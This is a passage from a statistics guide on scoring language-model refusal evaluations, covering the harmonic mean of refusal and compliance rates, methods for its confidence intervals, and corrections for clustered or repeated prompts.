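The usual argument for H is that a good result on one rate can't hide a bad result on the other. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the model without a filter answered nearly three quarters of the harmful prompts. Its arithmetic mean of 0.63 looks mediocre, while its H of 0.42 makes the failure clearer. H is also more sensitive to the lower rate. One more percentage point of refusal would raise this model's H by 1.2 points, compared with only 0.1 for one more point of compliance.

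HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard for guardrails (filters that flag harmful content), uses H for this reason. For each dataset, H is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content caught and the share of safe content passed. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of these scores within each group of datasets, so that high scores on easy datasets don't mask a low score on a hard one. It doesn't publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

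*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) applies the harmonic mean to individual answers, combining their quality with how well the model followed the required behaviour. It sets the score to zero if the model wrongly chose to answer or refuse. For one Qwen model, an unweighted mean of the paper's four components almost entirely hid the benefit of better refusal decisions. The zero penalises a wrong decision at least as strictly as the harmonic mean would, so this result supports penalising imbalance in general more than it supports H in particular.

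A paper's "harmonic average" may include more than refusal and compliance. Wang and colleagues add a score for general reasoning. Their preferred training method, IFPO, has a safety score of 98.87, an over-refusal rate of 6.00% and a reasoning score of 79.06, which give a three-way harmonic mean of 89.82. GRPO, the standard method it modifies, is slightly better on safety and over-refusal but worse on reasoning, and its three-way mean is 89.21. If the mean included only safety and compliance, GRPO would score higher, at 97.3 to IFPO's 96.4. Harmonic means from different papers are comparable only if they use the same inputs.

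### The case against a single score

H treats refusal and compliance symmetrically, although a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal rarely do equal damage. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. The paper's Helpfulness–Safety score is the harmonic mean of the score on benign tasks and one minus the score on harmful tasks. Its inputs are average task scores instead of refusal counts.

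Adding the guardrail to GPT-5.1 cut the harm score from 21.71 to 13.66, but the Helpfulness–Safety score fell slightly, from 80.31 to 79.73. This implies that the benign-task score dropped from about 82 to 74. A developer who worried mainly about harm would still choose the guardrail.

Different pairs of rates can also have the same H. With 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts, all three of these models have an H of 0.920:

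| Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 of 200 | 215 of 250 | 2 | 35 |
| 188 of 200 | 225 of 250 | 12 | 25 |
| 172 of 200 | 247 of 250 | 28 | 3 |

The bottom model answers 14 times as many harmful prompts as the top one. Balanced accuracy and Youden's index have the same problem with other pairs. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) uses a different trade-off score but warns that one system may score well by refusing harmful prompts selectively and another by refusing many safe ones too, so it also reports the separate outcome rates.

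A weighted harmonic mean can reflect unequal harms:

1/H = w/R + (1 − w)/C

With a weight w of 0.8 on refusal, the top model in the table scores 0.961 and the bottom one 0.883. The choice of 0.8 is hard to justify. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* similarly uses a loss function with separate weights for executing unsafe actions and interfering with safe ones. Such weights at least make the value judgement visible, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

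Another option is to limit one rate and compare the other. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits a model's weights so that the model refuses selected categories of request, and considers a configuration deployable only if it refuses at most 10% of benign prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also compare their filters with benign refusals limited to 4%. At that limit, the tiered filter did slightly better than a retuned single filter on the tuning prompts, but not consistently on held-out ones.

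A limit on over-refusal avoids the need to weigh the two kinds of error against each other below the cutoff, but a single prompt can change the result. The model in the running example refuses 25 of 250 benign prompts, exactly 10%, and would pass the limit in *C-ΔΘ*. One more refusal would disqualify it, even though the Wilson interval for its over-refusal rate runs from 6.9% to 14.3%.

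## Carrying the uncertainty of two rates into the harmonic mean

The harmonic-mean score H in the running example is 0.920, and it has a margin of error, as do the two rates it combines. The Wilson formula can't give this margin directly because it needs a count of k outcomes in n trials. H combines counts from two separate prompt sets and is not itself a proportion of prompts.

Pooling the two sets and entering a rate of 0.920 with n = 450 gives an interval from 0.891 to 0.941. This is about right, but only because the two sets have similar sizes. If the model had refused 47 of 50 harmful prompts and answered 900 of 1,000 benign ones, R, C and H would be the same, but the pooled calculation would use n = 1,050 and give a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The real margin would be about 3.3 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small harmful set.

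A sound method must start from the two separate counts. Four methods do this, and they differ mainly in how they combine the two errors and in what happens at rates of 0% and 100%.

### Endpoint substitution

H rises whenever one rate rises and the other stays the same, unless the other is zero. The lowest H compatible with both Wilson intervals therefore comes from the two lower limits, and the highest comes from the two upper limits. The Wilson interval is 89.8% to 96.5% for refusal and 85.7% to 93.1% for compliance, so the limits for H are

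2 × 0.898 × 0.857 / (0.898 + 0.857) = 0.877

2 × 0.965 × 0.931 / (0.965 + 0.931) = 0.948

If both true rates lie inside their intervals, the true H must lie between these limits. Two independent intervals with 95% coverage both contain their true rates 0.95², or about 90%, of the time, so the interval for H has at least about 90% coverage. Its actual coverage is higher because it can still contain the true H when one of the intervals misses its rate, or when both miss in opposite directions.

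The actual coverage is usually far above 95%. Let a be the part of H's standard error that comes from the refusal rate, and b the part that comes from the compliance rate. For small errors, H changes almost linearly, so the interval extends about z(a + b) on each side. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of H is only √(a² + b²).

If a and b are equal, the interval extends 2za on each side and the standard error is √2 · a, so each limit is √2 × 1.96, or 2.77, standard errors from the estimate. Under a normal approximation, coverage is then 99.4%. The interval misses only when the two rates err in the same direction by an average of more than 1.96 of their own standard errors. In the running example, a is 0.80 percentage points and b is 0.99, and coverage is also 99.4%. Coverage falls towards 95% only when one rate contributes nearly all the uncertainty.

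The extra coverage makes the interval about 40% wider than necessary, which is equivalent to discarding about half the prompts. *On ratio measures of population heterogeneity for meta-analyses* (2020) found the same problem with a different statistic. In its simulations, combining two 95% intervals was too conservative, while using one interval and treating the other parameter as known was too liberal. In the running example, treating the compliance rate as exactly 90% would give too narrow an interval for H, from 0.899 to 0.932.

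Lowering the confidence level of the two inputs is a partial remedy. If the two rates contribute equally, each Wilson interval should use z = 1.96/√2 = 1.39, a level of about 83%. Substituting those limits into the harmonic mean gives 0.891 to 0.941. But the right level depends on how evenly the rates contribute, so it would differ between evaluations.

### The delta method

The delta method replaces H with a straight-line approximation near the observed rates. The slope with respect to R is the change in H per unit change in R when C stays fixed. Differentiating 2RC/(R + C) gives

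[2C(R + C) − 2RC]/(R + C)² = 2C²/(R + C)²

By symmetry, the slope of H with respect to C is 2R²/(R + C)². In the running example, the slopes are 0.478 for R and 0.522 for C, so raising the refusal rate by one percentage point raises H by about 0.48 points, and raising the compliance rate by one point raises it by about 0.52.

For independent rates, the variance of H is approximately the sum of each rate's variance times its squared slope. With n harmful and m benign prompts, that is

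Var(H) ≈ [2C²/(R + C)²]² · R(1 − R)/n + [2R²/(R + C)²]² · C(1 − C)/m

The two terms are the squares of a and b above. Their sum gives a standard error of 1.28 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 0.920 ± 0.025, or 0.895 to 0.945.

This quick calculation shows which prompt set contributes more of the variance in H. Here the benign set contributes 60%, even though it is larger, because its observed rate is closer to 50% and H is slightly more sensitive to that rate.

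The delta method uses the variance at the observed rates, so it has the Wald interval's faults. If the model refuses all 200 harmful prompts and answers all 250 benign ones, both variances are zero and the interval for H runs from 1 to 1. If it makes one mistake on each set, the interval runs from 0.989 to an impossible 1.002. Calculating the limits on the log-odds scale prevents values above 1, but this fails for a perfect score because its log-odds are infinite.

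Perfect scores on both sets are common enough to reduce the delta interval's coverage noticeably. If both true rates are 99.5%, about 10% of tests with 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts would have no mistakes, and the interval would exclude the true H in all of them. With 30 prompts of each kind and true rates of 98%, 30% of tests would have no mistakes, so coverage can be at most 70%.

### Square-and-add and MOVER

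In 1998, R. G. Newcombe compared 11 ways to calculate an interval for the difference between two independent proportions. One of them combined the Wilson intervals for the two proportions by squaring and adding, and *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) reports that Newcombe recommended it. G. Y. Zou and A. Donner later generalised it to other quantities as the method of variance estimates recovery (MOVER).

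*The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (Nath, Saha and Wang, 2022) explains how to recover a variance from a confidence interval. In a simple interval, the lower limit l is z standard errors below the estimate θ̂, so dividing (θ̂ − l)² by z² gives the variance. An asymmetric interval gives two variances, one suited to values near the lower limit and the other to values near the upper limit.

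The lower limit of a sum of two quantities should be fairly close to the sum of their lower limits, so MOVER uses the variances recovered there. Variances of independent estimates add, which gives

L = θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ − √[(θ̂₁ − l₁)² + (θ̂₂ − l₂)²]

U = θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ + √[(u₁ − θ̂₁)² + (u₂ − θ̂₂)²]

*Bayesian computation for the common coefficient of variation of delta-lognormal distributions*, a study of rainfall in Thailand, uses the same reasoning for a sum. The Wilson interval suits this method particularly well because each of its limits is z standard errors from the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at that limit. The squared distance is therefore exactly z² times the binomial variance at the limit. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* writes its formula this way, using variances calculated at the Wilson limits. It proposes the method because the existing intervals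 for Youden's index were Wald-type and generally had unsatisfactory coverage. In the running example, Youden's index is 0.84, with a square-and-add interval from 0.780 to 0.880 and a Wald interval from 0.790 to 0.890.

*Simultaneous confidence intervals for all pairwise differences between the coefficients of variation* uses l₁ and u₂ for the lower limit of a difference θ₁ − θ₂, and u₁ and l₂ for the upper limit. Nath and colleagues mistakenly swap the two pairs. The swap doesn't affect the limits when the intervals are symmetric, but it does with Wilson intervals, which are asymmetric. For Youden's index, which is the refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, the swapped formula gives 0.800 to 0.900 instead of 0.780 to 0.880.

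The reciprocal of H is half the sum of 1/R and 1/C, so the table applies square-and-add to that sum rather than to H directly. The interval for 1/R runs from 1 divided by the upper limit for R to 1 divided by the lower limit, because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the limits.

| Quantity | Estimate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/R | 1.0638 | 1.0359 | 1.1135 |
| 1/C | 1.1111 | 1.0737 | 1.1675 |
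| 1/R + 1/C | 2.1749 | 2.1283 | 2.2501 |

The lower limit in the last row is 2.1749 − √(0.0279² + 0.0374²), and the upper limit is 2.1749 + √(0.0497² + 0.0564²). Dividing 2 by each limit converts them back to values of H and again reverses their order. The interval for H is 2/2.2501 to 2/2.1283, or 0.889 to 0.940.

This interval extends 3.1 points below the observed score and 2.0 points above it, because Wilson intervals extend further down than up when a rate is near 100%. It has almost the same width as the delta interval but lies slightly lower. A developer who had promised an H above 0.89 could support that claim with the delta interval but, narrowly, not with the MOVER interval.

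The improvement over the delta method depends on the quality of the two input intervals. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* notes that square-and-add for a difference of proportions reduces to the ordinary Wald interval when the inputs are Wald limits. *Confidence Intervals for the Risk Difference in Combined Unilateral and Bilateral Data* (2026) describes MOVER as giving better limits for small to moderate samples, and pairs it with Wilson and Agresti–Coull inputs.

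MOVER also has a version for ratios, but it doesn't apply directly to H because it requires independent estimates in the numerator and denominator, and R and C appear in both 2RC and R + C. Working with reciprocals avoids this problem as long as neither observed rate is zero.

### Simulation from Beta posteriors

The last method avoids approximating the variance of H. It draws many plausible values of R and C, computes H for each pair, and reports percentiles of the results. With a uniform prior on each rate, the procedure is:

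```
repeat 100,000 times:
    R = draw from Beta(188 + 1, 12 + 1)
    C = draw from Beta(225 + 1, 25 + 1)
    store 2 * R * C / (R + C)
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values
```

The resulting interval is about 0.889 to 0.939, nearly the same as the MOVER interval. Bowyer and colleagues use the same approach to compare two models, drawing each model's success rate from its own Beta posterior and computing the difference or odds ratio for each pair of draws. Their example code uses 2,000 draws, which for H in the running example would give a typical error of about 0.0008 in each limit, enough to change the third decimal place. With 100,000 draws, the typical error is about 0.0001.

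The draws also give the posterior probability that the true score exceeds 0.90. It is about 88%, the share of draws with an H above 0.90. Using the Jeffreys prior for both rates would raise both limits by about 0.002, which is small compared with the width of the interval. The prior matters more when the prompt sets are small.

If the rates R and C have independent uniform priors, the prior on their harmonic mean H is not uniform: before any data, H is more likely to be in the middle of the range than near 1. This has little effect with hundreds of prompts in both sets, but it matters when one set is empty.

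### Perfect scores, zero rates and empty sets

The table gives the 95% interval for H from each method in the running example and in three harder cases.

| Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Endpoint substitution | Delta method | MOVER on reciprocals | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 of 200 | 225 of 250 | 0.877 to 0.948 | 0.895 to 0.945 | 0.889 to 0.940 | 0.889 to 0.939 |
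| 200 of 200 | 250 of 250 | 0.983 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.988 to 1 | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| 188 of 200 | 0 of 250 | 0 to 0.030 | 0 to 0 | Undefined | 0.0002 to 0.029 |
| 188 of 200 | No prompts | 0 to 0.982 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.049 to 0.955 |

When both scores are perfect, only the delta method gives an interval of zero width. The simulated interval excludes the observed score of 1, just as the uniform-prior interval for a single rate excludes a perfect score. A simple fix is to raise the upper limit to 1 and leave the lower limit unchanged. When the model answers none of the benign prompts, the same fix lowers the lower limit to 0.

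When both scores are perfect, the lower limit can be checked exactly. The probability of two perfect scores is R²⁰⁰ × C²⁵⁰. For a given H, this is largest when all the mistakes are on the harmful set, because that set has fewer prompts on which a mistake could appear. With C = 1, the probability falls to 2.5% when R is 98.2%, which gives an H of 0.991. A model with any lower H would get two perfect scores less than 2.5% of the time, so the limits of 0.983 and 0.988 in the table are both cautious for this outcome.

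A model that answers none of the 250 benign prompts has an observed H of 0. The delta method fails again because the estimated variance of the compliance rate is zero, and H does not change with the refusal rate when compliance is zero. MOVER fails because 1/C is infinite. Endpoint substitution uses the Wilson limits for compliance directly, 0% and 1.5%, and gives a range for H from 0 to 0.030.

That upper limit is reasonable. H can't be more than twice the lower of the two rates, so a true H above 0.030 requires a compliance rate of at least 1.5%. A model with a 1.5% compliance rate would answer none of 250 benign prompts about 2.3% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%.

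MOVER can still give a result here if the evaluator takes the limit as the observed compliance rate approaches zero. Although 1/C grows without bound, the lower confidence limit for 1/R + 1/C approaches the observed 1/R plus 1 divided by the upper confidence limit for C. The upper limit for H is then 2 × 0.94 × 0.0151/(0.94 + 0.0151), or 0.030, and the lower limit is 0.

A variant without reciprocals is easier to program. The evaluator moves one rate at a time to its lower Wilson limit and records how far H falls. The lower limit for H is H minus the square root of the sum of the two squared drops. The upper limit uses the upper Wilson limits in the same way. This variant gives 0.889 to 0.940 in the running example, 0.988 to 1 for two perfect scores, and 0 to 0.030 when the model answers no benign prompts. It has the same approximate justification as the delta method but uses better limits,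 and it needs no special treatment for a rate of zero.

If the benign set is empty, H has no point estimate because the compliance rate is 0/0. The Wilson interval for compliance is then 0% to 100%, and endpoint substitution gives H a range of 0 to 0.982. The upper limit is below 1 because, even with perfect compliance, a refusal rate of 96.5% can't produce a score above 0.982. If both sets are empty, the range is 0 to 1.

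The simulated interval for an empty benign set, 0.049 to 0.955, only looks more informative than the endpoint range. Its compliance draws come straight from the uniform prior, so the median H of about 0.65 reflects that prior as much as the model's behaviour. An evaluator who ran the code without checking for empty sets could publish 0.65 as a measured score. As with a single rate, the correct entry for H is "no data", with the endpoint range as the interval.

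### Evidence from studies of F1

No published study appears to have measured how often any of these intervals contains the true H. The closest evidence concerns F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, compared four methods. They use a quantity called F*, the number of true positives divided by the number of items that are positive, predicted positive or both. In a refusal test, that is the number of refused harmful prompts divided by the number of all harmful prompts plus refused benign ones. F1 depends only on this one share:

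F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*)

F* is a proportion whose numerator and denominator are both counts, so it has a Wilson interval. Lam and colleagues' Wilson indirect method computes that interval and converts its limits to F1. Their Wilson direct method expresses the variance of F1 as a function of the true F1 and solves the resulting fourth-degree equation. They also tested a Clopper–Pearson interval for F*, converted in the same way, and a Wald interval, which applies the delta method to F1.

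They simulated a million datasets for each of 18 conditions, using six sample sizes and three combinations of prevalence, precision and recall. The true F1 was 0.80 in two of these combinations and 0.32 in the third. The table gives the range of coverage of nominal 95% intervals across the three combinations.

| Items in the test set | Clopper–Pearson | Wald | Wilson direct | Wilson indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
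| 25 | 97.1% to 97.6% | 90.3% to 92.9% | 94.9% to 95.3% | 95.0% to 95.4% |
| 100 | 96.2% to 96.4% | 94.1% to 94.4% | 94.9% to 95.0% | 94.9% to 95.2% |
| 500 | 95.5% to 95.7% | 94.8% to 94.9% | 94.9% to 95.0% | 95.0% |

With 25 items, up to 23% of the Wald intervals went outside the range from 0 to 1, and up to 1.3% had zero width. Neither Wilson method had these problems, and both had good coverage. In small samples, which method gave the shorter interval depended on the F1 score, with the indirect interval shorter when F1 was high.

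The differences were much smaller in a real example. A language model that identified suggestions in forum posts had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.740. The Wald interval was 0.674 to 0.807 and the Wilson indirect interval was 0.669 to 0.801.

Bowyer and colleagues compared delta, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for F1 on small simulated evaluations. They drew the probabilities of the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) from a uniform prior. Their Bayesian intervals used the same prior and so, as expected, had close to nominal coverage. The bootstrap's coverage was consistently too low. In their summary table, they rate the delta method and the bootstrap as poor in both coverage and efficiency for small samples. The delta formula in their appendix is algebraically the same as Lam and colleagues' Wald formula, so both groups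 criticise the same interval.

These results don't transfer directly to H, partly because H depends on two independent proportions. No single proportion corresponds to F*, so the Wilson indirect method has no counterpart for H.

The sampling model also differs, because both studies fix the total number of items and let the number of positives vary by chance, whereas a refusal test fixes the numbers of harmful and benign prompts separately. This changes the standard error even for F1. In the running example, F1 is 0.910, and its standard error is 1.47 percentage points under the studies' model but 1.37 with both set sizes fixed. Applying the published formula to this refusal test would therefore overstate the standard error by about 7%.

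Lam and colleagues' scenarios also stop well short of the rates above 95% that many safety tests report, so their results for the Wald interval with 100 or more items are weak evidence that it works for a model that makes almost no mistakes. The studies do support generally preferring methods that start from a good interval over those that use the variance at the observed rates, which favours MOVER over the delta method for H. Direct evidence would require calculating each method's coverage over a grid of true refusal and compliance rates.

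### A Wilson interval for two proportions

A natural alternative is to extend Wilson's derivation to two unknown rates at once. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, does this for the difference p₁ − p₂ between two independent proportions. Write d for the observed difference. The method keeps both unknown rates in the variance and considers every pair that satisfies

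(d − p₁ + p₂)² ≤ z² · [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With two rates, the inequality gives an ellipse of pairs (p₁, p₂) rather than the interval it gives for a single proportion. The method keeps only the part of the ellipse where both rates lie between 0 and 1, and the confidence interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of p₁ − p₂ in that part. Mohammed derives closed-form formulas for these limits in six cases and shows that using the largest possible variance for each candidate difference gives the same limits.

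The interval never has zero width, and its limits are always possible values. Under the normal approximation, its coverage is at least the nominal level. However, coverage can be too high when both proportions are extreme.

This method applies to Youden's index, which is a difference between two rates, and therefore to balanced accuracy. In the running example, it gives Youden's index an interval of 0.781 to 0.884, close to the 0.780 to 0.880 from square-and-add. By Mohammed's formula, the method's coverage here is about 95.7% if the true rates equal the observed ones, slightly above the nominal 95%.

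Mohammed's method doesn't cover H. The only data the ellipse uses are the observed difference and the set sizes, but pairs of rates with the same difference can have different harmonic means. A model that refuses every harmful prompt and half the benign ones has a difference of 0.50 and an H of 0.67. A model that refuses 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones has the same difference but an H of 0.75. The method would give both models the same interval.

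Taking the smallest and largest H over the ellipse would not solve the problem. The ellipse in the running example contains a refusal rate of 84% with a compliance rate of 100%, because the difference is still 0.84, even though the separate counts rule out both rates. A Wilson-type interval for H would need an inequality built from the observed H and its own variance. Mohammed's argument that the interval is the shortest of its kind also requires the difference to be a linear function of the two rates, and H is not linear in them.

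### Matched harmful and benign prompts

The calculations so far assume that the refusal and compliance rates are independent. That is reasonable when different people write the two sets or when the prompts cover different topics, but it may fail if each benign prompt is a rewritten harmful one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* matches its harmful prompts, which concern hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law, with benign prompts of similar meaning. The Wilson interval it reports for each rate doesn't require independence between the sets, but an interval for H would.

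With n matched pairs, let P be the share of pairs in which the model gets both prompts right, refusing the harmful one and answering the benign one. The covariance of the two observed rates is (P − RC)/n. The delta method then needs one more term:

2 · [2C²/(R + C)²] · [2R²/(R + C)²] · (P − RC)/n

This follows from the general delta formula in Bowyer and colleagues' appendix, which includes the full covariance matrix. The evaluator has to keep the results for each pair, because the totals for the two sets aren't enough to calculate P.

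A model that reacts more to the topic than to the request will often refuse both prompts in a pair or answer both. It then gets exactly one of them right, which makes the covariance negative and the interval for H narrower. A positive covariance requires pairs in which the model answers the harmful prompt and refuses the benign one. Confusing or mislabeled pairs might cause this, but it should be less common.

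When both rates are high, negative covariance can't reduce the margin of error for H by much. Suppose a model refuses 188 of the harmful prompts and answers 180 of the benign ones in a set of 200 pairs. If we assume independence, the margin is 2.7 points. If the 12 mistakes on harmful prompts and the 20 on benign ones all fall in different pairs, the margin drops only to 2.6 points. If every pair with a mistake on the harmful prompt also has one on the benign prompt, the margin rises to 3.5 points.

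The effect can be larger for a model with lower rates. With 500 pairs and both rates at 60%, the margin is 3.0 points under independence and 1.8 points if no pair contains two mistakes. *Faithfulness to Refusal* disables selected neurons to find out how much refusal depends on them. Rates well below 90% are possible in such a study, so the covariance term is worth calculating.

MOVER needs a similar correction. If r is the correlation between the two observed rates, the evaluator adds 2r times the product of the two distances to the sum of squares under each square root. Endpoint substitution needs no correction, because the chance that at least one of two 95% intervals misses its true rate is at most 10%, however the rates are related.

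Independent Beta draws are not suitable for simulating matched pairs. The evaluator can instead sort the pairs into four groups (both right, only the harmful prompt right, only the benign prompt right, both wrong) and draw the four probabilities together from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues do this for F1, adding 1 to each of the four counts. Adding ½ to each count instead gives each rate a uniform prior, as in the simulation for independent sets.

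## When prompts are not independent or labels are wrong

The Wilson interval for 188 refusals in 200 prompts, 89.8% to 96.5%, assumes that the prompts are independent and every label is correct. Correlation between prompts usually makes the interval too narrow, which an evaluator can correct by reducing n. Changing n doesn't correct for judge errors, because they shift the whole interval.

### The design effect

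Evaluators often write a few templates and fill in each one several ways, for example by making the same request about five drugs. A model that answers one variant is then more likely to answer the others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if outcomes are no more alike within a template than across templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always have the same outcome.

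Suppose each template has m variants. The variance of their total includes m individual variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the observed rate over all n prompts is therefore

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second factor is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information.

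If the 200 harmful prompts in the running example came from 40 templates with five variants each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and the effective sample size would be 91. With the observed rate still at 94%, the Wilson interval would then run from 87.1% to 97.3%, about one and a half times as wide as before.

If a model refuses 94% of prompts and the correlation between variants of the same template is 0.3, then when it answers one variant, it will answer another from that template 34% of the time, compared with 6% if the prompts were independent.

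Adding variants to existing templates soon stops helping. The table assumes a ρ of 0.3 throughout.

| Templates | Variants of each | Prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 6.7 | 119 |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 2.2 | 364 |

With 40 templates, the effective sample size can never exceed 40/0.3, or 133, however many variants the evaluator writes.

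### Estimating the correlation from the results

The results contain some information about ρ. Miller's clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues also tested, adds the observed covariances within each cluster to the usual variance. With 40 templates of five prompts each and an overall failure rate of 6%, the average is 0.3 failures per template. To compute the standard error, the evaluator subtracts 0.3 from each template's failure count, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by 200, the total number of prompts.

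If the 12 failures fall in 12 different templates, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, slightly less than the ordinary 1.7. If six templates have 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 failures, the standard error is 2.5 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. If two templates fail on all five variants and a third fails on two, it is 3.5 points. The observed refusal rate is 94% in all three cases, so readers can't tell them apart from the total alone.

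The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few clusters or few failures. Like the Wald standard error, it is zero when the model refuses every prompt.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with clustered questions. For each evaluation, they drew an overall success rate, a separate rate for each cluster and then the individual answers. Their settings imply strong correlation, with an average ρ of about 0.6. Intervals based on the central limit theorem had the wrong coverage in small samples, with or without the clustered correction. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which ignore clustering, also had the wrong coverage.

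Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. It draws many pairs of values for the overall rate and the strength of clustering, weights each pair by how well it fits the cluster totals, and uses percentiles of the weighted overall rates as the interval. The prior matched the simulated data, as in their simulations of independent questions, which accounts for this model's good coverage but not for the other methods' poor coverage.

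### When a few sources supply most of the prompts

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on real evaluation results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in fixed templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the full pool.

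| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of scores more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates instead of individual problems, did much better, but ten templates are too few to show adequately how templates differ.

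Qiu's solution is to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot test or the published results of earlier models. For GSM-Symbolic, the pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the ordinary interval had to be 2.8 times as wide. Widening it raised coverage from about half to 93%. A pilot needed around 15 source questions to be reliable. With six, the predicted spread was sometimes 38% too low.

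Even a small correlation can matter when clusters are large. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ was about 0.04, but 40 tasks from a single repository still give a design effect of about 2.4. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained the score on the full benchmark 53% of the time with two repositories. With one repository they never did, because resampling it always returns the same tasks. Intervals widened using a ρ from earlier submissions contained the full score 94% to 95% of the time.

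These values of ρ come from mathematics and coding, so we can't apply them to refusals. Qiu also warns that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. A refusal test needs its own estimate, preferably from running several earlier models on the same prompts.

The choice of clusters matters too. On MATH-500, another mathematics set, Qiu treated each combination of subject and difficulty as a cluster. The design effect predicted the extra spread quite well when the mix of subjects and difficulties varied from draw to draw. When every draw had the same mix, ordinary intervals were wide enough, with 99% coverage. A refusal benchmark with a fixed quota for each harm category also has the same mix in every draw. Its templates count as clusters if a new version of the set would replace them, but categories that would appear in every version don't.

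### Bootstrapping families of prompts

Safety datasets often consist of variations on a small number of original prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 harmful HarmBench prompts into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases with slots, translated the resulting templates and filled the slots with new harmful or benign terms. In some versions, the new terms refer to local groups, places or events.

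Their confidence intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing original prompts ("seeds") with replacement, including every descendant of the chosen seeds and recalculating the rate. For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely) was 12.2% on the localized prompts, with an interval of 8.4% to 16.5%. Treating all 9,463 localized prompts as independent would give an interval of about 11.6% to 12.9%.

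The wider interval corresponds to roughly 250 independent prompts. For the translated prompts, the effective sample size depends on the model. Olmo-3.1-32B had an attack success rate of 13.7%, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%, which corresponds to about 2,000 independent prompts. That is more than the number of seeds, because translations of the same request sometimes had different outcomes, but it is a tiny fraction of the benchmark's prompts.

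The cluster bootstrap fails when there are no harmful answers. Olmo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B answered none of the 200 original English prompts, and the published interval for both is 0.0% to 0.0%. Each seed has only one English prompt, so an ordinary Wilson interval applies, with an upper limit of 1.9%. If a model also refused every translated variant, a cautious way to avoid claiming certainty would be to use the Wilson interval with n equal to the number of seeds.

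Ma and colleagues use a bootstrap over harmful behaviours for their average safety score but Wilson intervals for the individual benchmarks. Their AdvBench result comes from 516 conversations in which five kinds of attack target the same roughly 100 behaviours. For an untrained Llama model, they report a safe rate of 54.5% with a margin of 4.3 percentage points. If the correlation ρ within each behaviour were 0.3, the margin would be about 6.3 points. The best defences score higher than the base model by far more than that, but some weaker defences differ from each other by only a few points.

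### Several responses to the same prompt

Five responses to each of 100 prompts are a special case of clustering, with the prompt as the cluster. With x again as the probability that the model refuses a given prompt, N prompts and r responses to each, the variance of the average refusal rate is

[Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/r]/N

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term, not the variation from the choice of prompts. In the design effect, ρ is Var(x)/[p(1 − p)].

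Suppose 470 of those 500 responses are refusals, again 94%. The interval depends heavily on how consistent the responses to each prompt are.

| Consistency of the five responses | Effective sample size | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 500 | 91.6% to 95.8% |
| Mostly the same (ρ = 0.8) | 119 | 88.2% to 97.0% |
| Always the same (ρ = 1) | 100 | 87.5% to 97.2% |

Repeated sampling is more useful when the model's responses to the same prompt vary more. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is one third, and five responses to each of 100 prompts give as much information as 214 independent trials. Sampling more responses per prompt cannot raise that number above 300.

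Some papers use the number of responses as n. For example, Weidener and colleagues' interval for 72 refusals in 75 responses, five to each of 15 prompts, is 88.9% to 98.6%. Using the 15 prompts as n would give 73.7% to 99.5%, and the appropriate interval lies somewhere between these two. The model can't have been consistent on every prompt, because there were three non-refusals, and consistency would have made that number a multiple of five.

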